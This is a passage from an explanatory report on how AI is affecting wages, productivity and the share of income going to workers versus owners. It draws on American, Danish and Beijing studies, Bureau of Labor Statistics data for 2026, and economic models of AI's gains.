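This seems to contradict the American résumé study, but the two define adoption differently. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots, which an employer can do by sending an email. A firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations has probably changed more. If Danish employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve, those with and without chatbots may have done so equally, and comparing them would not show it. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before agents could do much of a junior's job, while the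 American payroll gap was still widening in mid-2026.

### Slower wage growth in the United States

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, and a colleague, concludes that AI is affecting pay before jobs. They compared occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's index to measure exposure to AI. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in others, while employment showed no significant change. They estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

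The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, 5.4% in the next, 4.0% in the third and zero in the best-paid quarter, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI is widening pay gaps, whereas Althoff and Reichardt forecast that the lowest-paid workers would gain most.

The sample is too small to support that much detail. Apollo could match only 321 of about 800 occupations, and 11 of those counted as highly exposed. If the 11 were weighted equally, a single occupation whose pay fell 20 points behind would account for 1.8 of the 6.7 points. On average, each pay group can contain only about three of the 11.

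Economists raised further doubts when CNBC covered the paper in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包*, 2026). Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute pointed out that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other workers. Those workers' pay would then rise, and programmers would fall behind even though their own pay had not dropped. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet of an effect on the wages of any industry or group. He does think AI is starting to affect entry-level jobs, and that it may eventually reduce pay more than employment in America because the labour market is fluid and the safety net weak.

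Pay growth could also slow because workers fear being replaced. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people may discourage employees from asking for a rise or changing jobs. If so, pay growth would slow most in occupations where people expect AI to do the work well, whether or not it does. An occupation's exposure score would then partly measure how worried its workers are.

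Other studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed American occupations after ChatGPT's release. In the ADP data, people who stayed in exposed jobs had slightly slower pay growth than those who stayed in less exposed jobs, while starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. On present evidence, any effect on American pay is small or has only just begun.

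### Falling pay for skilled work in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, found a much larger effect on pay. They collected about 5 million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and used five language models to rate how exposed each job was to AI. They compared neighbourhoods by their exposure in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so that AI's effects could not influence the ranking.

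In 2023, a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed to AI than another offered wages about 17.5% lower than its earlier position would predict. In 2024 the difference was about 10%, which could be due to chance. The extra pay that went with exposure also shrank as workers' education rose. He and colleagues say this is because AI makes coding, writing and data analysis easier, so people with less education can do them, and because educated workers kept moving into the city centre to compete for the remaining skilled work.

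This would fit the second row of the table, where experts' pay falls because others can now do their work. The skill premium, the extra pay that more educated workers receive, would shrink because wages fell at the top.

But advertised wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The government was restricting technology companies at the time, and a property slump followed. He and colleagues adjusted for both and for the pandemic, and the estimate did not shrink. Oddly, the effect still weakened in 2024, when models were better and more people used them. He and colleagues suggest that workers had begun to adapt by changing occupations or learning new skills. The data also cover advertised rather than actual pay, so some of the fall could come from firms advertising fewer senior posts.

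### What occupational averages hide

Exposure measures give everyone with the same job title the same score. If half the accountants in a country use AI to earn 10% more, and the other half earn 10% less because they lose clients, the average accountant's pay doesn't change. An economist comparing average pay across occupations would miss both changes. The Danish survey avoids this problem because it asked individuals, but few countries can link such answers to earnings records.

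A comparison between occupations also misses any effect that AI has on all of them equally. If AI lowered everyone's wages by 5%, the relative wages of exposed and unexposed workers wouldn't change, and the estimate would be zero. Programmers who can't find work may apply for unexposed jobs and push down pay there, which would make the effect on programmers look smaller than it is.

Payrolls don't record why someone left, so it is hard to check companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. Some of these companies may have hired too many people. The American payroll data show fewer departures since 2022, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that graduates in exposed jobs are losing them more often.

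An average also cannot show whether success has become more random, but Danish records could. Humlum and Vestergaard report that by December 2024, changes in earnings among otherwise similar workers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Researchers could compare that figure with the equivalent for periods before 2022 and check whether workers whose earnings grew faster than their peers' in one year did so again the next.

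## National productivity and the share of income going to workers

Comparing occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones misses any effect that AI has on both. National statistics include such effects because they add up everything a country produces and everything its employers pay workers. They can show whether people produce more per hour of work and how the income is divided between workers and owners.

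### From task savings to national output

Economists often turn savings on particular tasks into a national figure with a version of Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs combined, mainly labour and capital. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it also rises when workers get more equipment.

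Suppose a country spends $10 of every $100 on tasks that AI can help with, and AI cuts their cost by 20%. That frees $2 worth of labour and equipment to make something else, so output rises by about 2%.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu applied the formula to tasks making up 4.6% of output, with an average saving of about 14.4%. This gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. If pay rose by the same percentage, someone earning $60,000 would earn about $400 a year more at the end of the decade.

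Acemoglu took his inputs from studies available in 2024, which mostly tested assistants far weaker than today's agents, so his 0.66% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The formula is still useful with newer inputs. The first row below is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of output in affected tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
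| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.58% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 1.5% |

The share of output that comes from the tasks AI does limits how much it can raise total output. If AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of the work at no cost, and the country still needed every task in the same proportions, output would rise by only about 4.8%. For a larger gain, AI would have to take on more tasks.

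Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors with newer evidence. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and takes the savings from studies of businesses that had adopted the technology. A job in which AI can do 45% of the activities therefore counts as unexposed until the models improve slightly.

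The formula works well only for small changes. If AI makes legal drafting very cheap and clients don't buy much more of it, drafting becomes a smaller part of the economy and further improvements add less, but if clients buy far more, further improvements add more. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that the calculation leaves out research. If AI lets scientists make discoveries faster, the gain keeps growing, and the essay suggests that even a fairly mild change in how research works could double the rate of productivity growth.

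### Forecasts from 0.1% to 30% a year

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Shenk contrasts Acemoglu's estimate, which he gives as 0.71%, with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. The difference is far larger, because Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one. Growth of 18% a year for ten years would make an economy 5.2 times its original size.

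Part of the disagreement is about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu expects it to handle "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success, and to change little in nursing, teaching or the skilled trades. As AI takes over the easy work, he expects people to move into the hard work, where productivity barely rises. Korinek thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that better models will keep taking on harder tasks.

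Forecasters also disagree about how quickly organisations can adopt AI. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect regulation, licensing and legal liability to slow adoption, and they estimate a gain of barely 0.5% a year. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects investors to pay for whatever works, and projects 1.5% a year. Getting that figure from the formula would take assumptions similar to those in the last row of the table, although Goldman's figure may also include the effect of extra equipment. The highest forecasts assume that AI can do research, so that growth speeds up each year.

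Shenk suggests watching pay to see whether Acemoglu or Korinek is right about tasks. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses and tradespeople keep theirs, that would support Acemoglu's view. Korinek's view would gain support if wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain. In May 2026 Shenk thought the sceptics were ahead, because those gaps weren't shrinking, fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI, and scientific productivity hadn't started to rise.

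The evidence on science is changing quickly. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, point to the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, and to the use of AI coding tools to speed up AI research. A proof can take years to affect what people produce or earn, so these examples are evidence about what AI can do but, so far, provide little evidence about its effect on GDP.

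### American productivity and pay in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports labour productivity every quarter for businesses outside farming. It first estimated that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (*Productivity News Releases*) and by 2.1% over the previous four quarters (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The revised release of 8 December, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised these figures to 4.9% and 2.4%.

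An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity rose by about 1.2% in the quarter, and the revision came from raising estimated output by about 0.3%. Figures for a single quarter routinely move this much, so longer periods are a better guide.

| Period | Average growth in labour productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
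| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Latest four quarters | 2.4% |

Since 2019, productivity has grown about as fast as its post-war average, after a slow decade. But nearly half of the time since 2019 came before ChatGPT was released.

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the current trend in productivity growth a little higher, at 2.5%, but questions whether the official figures count all the hours worked. The government corrects its job counts using firms' reports for state unemployment insurance, and many firms leave unauthorised immigrants out of those reports. If the official figures miss some hours as a result, they overstate output per hour.

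The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) explains that productivity growth usually does more than anything else to raise incomes over the long run. Over the latest four quarters, though, hourly compensation, including benefits, rose 4.2% before inflation and only 0.7% after it, less than a third of the rise in productivity. Some of that inflation comes from AI. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other components, and that software prices have risen too, by enough to push up headline inflation.

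Pay that lags behind productivity lowers the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the revised release it was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The arithmetic is simple if everything is measured in the same prices:

labour share = real hourly pay / output per hour

Workers' share of income would fall from 53.6% to 52.7% in one year if pay rose by 0.7% and output per hour by 2.4%. The actual change may have differed, because consumer prices and the prices businesses charge don't move together.

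By contrast, profit per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose by 18.7% over the four quarters, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%. These figures are consistent with owners getting most of the gains, but they don't show that AI is responsible. The labour share was falling long before language models existed, and the evidence that pay has grown more slowly in exposed occupations is disputed.

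### Whether industries that use more AI improved more

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have grown fastest where people use AI most. Technology and finance adopted it early, and a lot of professional work, such as law, consulting and accounting, is highly exposed to it. The table compares 2024 productivity growth in these industries with growth in some where AI can do less of the work, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025).

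| Industry | Output | Capital | Labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +4.1% | +6.5% | −0.9% | +0.8% |
| Professional and technical services | +3.6% | +4.6% | +0.8% | +1.2% |
| Finance and insurance | +2.0% | +2.6% | 0.0% | −0.8% |
| Retail trade | +6.2% | +3.6% | −0.8% | +6.0% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | +3.9% | −2.4% | +0.7% | +4.2% |
| Construction | +3.6% | +3.6% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
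| Restaurants and hotels | +1.3% | +0.9% | +0.7% | +0.3% |

The simple average for the first three industries is 0.4%, against about 0.7% for the other 17 in the release. Without retail and agriculture, which had exceptional years, the second average falls to about 0.2%. On this evidence, industries that used more AI in 2024 did not clearly improve more.

The evidence for an effect is stronger in professional and technical services. Total factor productivity in that industry grew by 2.5% a year between 2019 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026). The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) attributes to the industry about two-thirds of the increase in total factor productivity's contribution to growth compared with 2007–2019. But the industry's productivity grew by 1.2% in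 2024, about half its five-year average, so most of the improvement came before language models were in wide use.

The November 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* extends the series to 2025, when coding agents started to spread, so it is the natural source for repeating this comparison.

The evidence from labour productivity is more dramatic. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker rose by 13.7% in that sector between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its productivity has long grown faster, averaging 7.68% a year since 2010 against 1.22% for the whole economy, but the recent gap is unusually wide.

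The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but accounts for roughly 7% of output, because each of its workers produces about four times the national average. If AI caused all of the growth above the usual 7.68%, it added about 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth in one year. Such a large effect from one sector would make Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over a decade look far too low.

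It is an upper limit, however. In 2024 the information sector's output per unit of labour rose by about 5% while its total factor productivity rose by 0.8%, because it used much more equipment and fewer people. Data centre construction since then has probably had the same effect on a larger scale. AI companies are also part of this sector, and Carollo and colleagues note that firms making AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Growth in their sales counts towards the sector's productivity even if their customers gain nothing.

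Labour productivity growth also varied widely within the information sector in 2025. Among 30 service industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), the sector had both the largest rise, 12.9% for software publishers, and the largest fall, 10.8% for wired telecommunications carriers.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. Imported parts don't count, so if a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on imported chips, only $30 counts as American production. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply.

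The same economists find only small effects of AI on national productivity so far and think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. However, the economists expect large and lasting effects eventually. They also finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

Total factor productivity gives the sceptics some support. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024. Growth had also slowed in both of the previous two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). AI use was rising quickly during that period. Output grew by 2.6% in 2025, and about two-thirds of that came from using more capital and labour.

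Executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though the effect isn't clear in national data, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Investors like to hear about AI, so executives have a reason to mention it. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. It cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession.

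Both sides may be right, because AI could be raising productivity substantially in a few industries that are too small, or adopted it too recently, to move the national average much. If productivity growth began to accelerate in 2026, the five-year averages would not reveal it, and one good quarter is too little data to confirm it.

### If the owners take the gains

The broad-gains, skilled-elite and random-success scenarios describe how the gains divide among people who work or run businesses. In any of them, owners of capital might take most of the gains. The economist Andrew Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, expects AI to narrow pay gaps between workers but thinks it could still make society more unequal.

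Suppose a firm has three workers and one owner.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest worker's pay | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Middle worker's pay | $60,000 | $62,000 |
| Strongest worker's pay | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| Owner's income | $120,000 | $183,000 |
| Strongest worker's pay divided by weakest's | 2 | 1.3 |
| Workers' share of the total | 60% | 51% |

AI raised average pay at the firm by 4% and made wages more equal, but the owner's income rose by 53%, which a study of wages alone would miss.

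Leigh gives several reasons to expect something like this. When AI does a task that a person used to do, the payment goes to whoever owns the AI. He cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so wealthy households pull further ahead as their returns compound. Businesses owned their machines when electricity and computers spread, but many now rent AI from a handful of companies. Leigh compares those companies to toll roads that every bank, law firm and shop has to use. Countries such as India and the Philippines, which sell office services abroad, could also lose income to the AI companies.

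*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a different result with a model in which people make AI, so some of what customers pay for AI becomes wages. The model has three groups of workers: those who build AI, such as machine learning engineers; those who do work AI can replace, such as customer service and routine coding; and those who do neither, such as nurses and managers. As AI improves and the economy grows, the first group's wages grow faster than GDP, the second group's wages fall, and the third group's wages grow in line with GDP.

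The gap between the winners and losers depends on how good AI is. An employer won't pay a replaceable worker more than it costs to rent AI for the same job, and AI costs less as it improves. While some people still compete with AI for that work, the model gives

builders' wage / replaceable workers' wage = (c × A)^(1/b)

where A is the productivity of AI, b is the builders' share of the cost of making it and c is a constant. If builders account for half the cost, doubling the productivity of AI makes the wage ratio four times as large. The number of people in each group makes no difference to this ratio.

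The model therefore predicts an elite of people who make AI, whose advantage doesn't depend on how well they write prompts. It is only a partial answer to Leigh, because it leaves out chips and buildings. When AI companies compete, all income in the model goes to some kind of worker, so the labour share can't fall.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI. Compared with competing companies, it charges more and sells less, so AI spreads more slowly, fewer people lose work, and wage gaps stay smaller. But the economy is smaller, and the company keeps the profit. This is close to Leigh's prediction of more equal pay and richer owners. Early on, a tax on that profit wouldn't raise enough to compensate the workers AI replaces, though eventually it would.

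Much then depends on whether AI companies can keep prices well above their costs. Carollo and colleagues report that a handful of firms dominate the American market, but that models anyone can download are improving quickly. Fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used such models in March 2026, and business use was about as low. But downloadable models have made large recent gains on services that let programmers choose among many models. If other customers follow, the companies Leigh worries about will find it harder to keep prices high, and more of the gain will go to the businesses that use AI. Workers at those businesses would still have to bargain for a share.

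### What totals can't say about who wins

The latest 2.4% rise in productivity is consistent with every scenario, just as the five workers in the earlier example averaged 7.8 units in each. If the most productive 1% of workers initially made 5% of all output, they could account for the whole rise by producing 48% more. A lucky 1% of workers with average output could also account for it by producing 3.4 times as much as before.

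The labour share has a similar limitation, especially for the self-employed. The Bureau can't observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so it assumes that they earn about as much per hour as employees do and counts the rest as non-labour income. If a solo founder works 2,000 hours and earns $2 million, and similar employees earn $50 an hour, only $100,000 counts as labour income. A few extraordinarily successful founders would therefore lower the labour share just as higher profits at a large AI company would, whether the founders were skilled or lucky.
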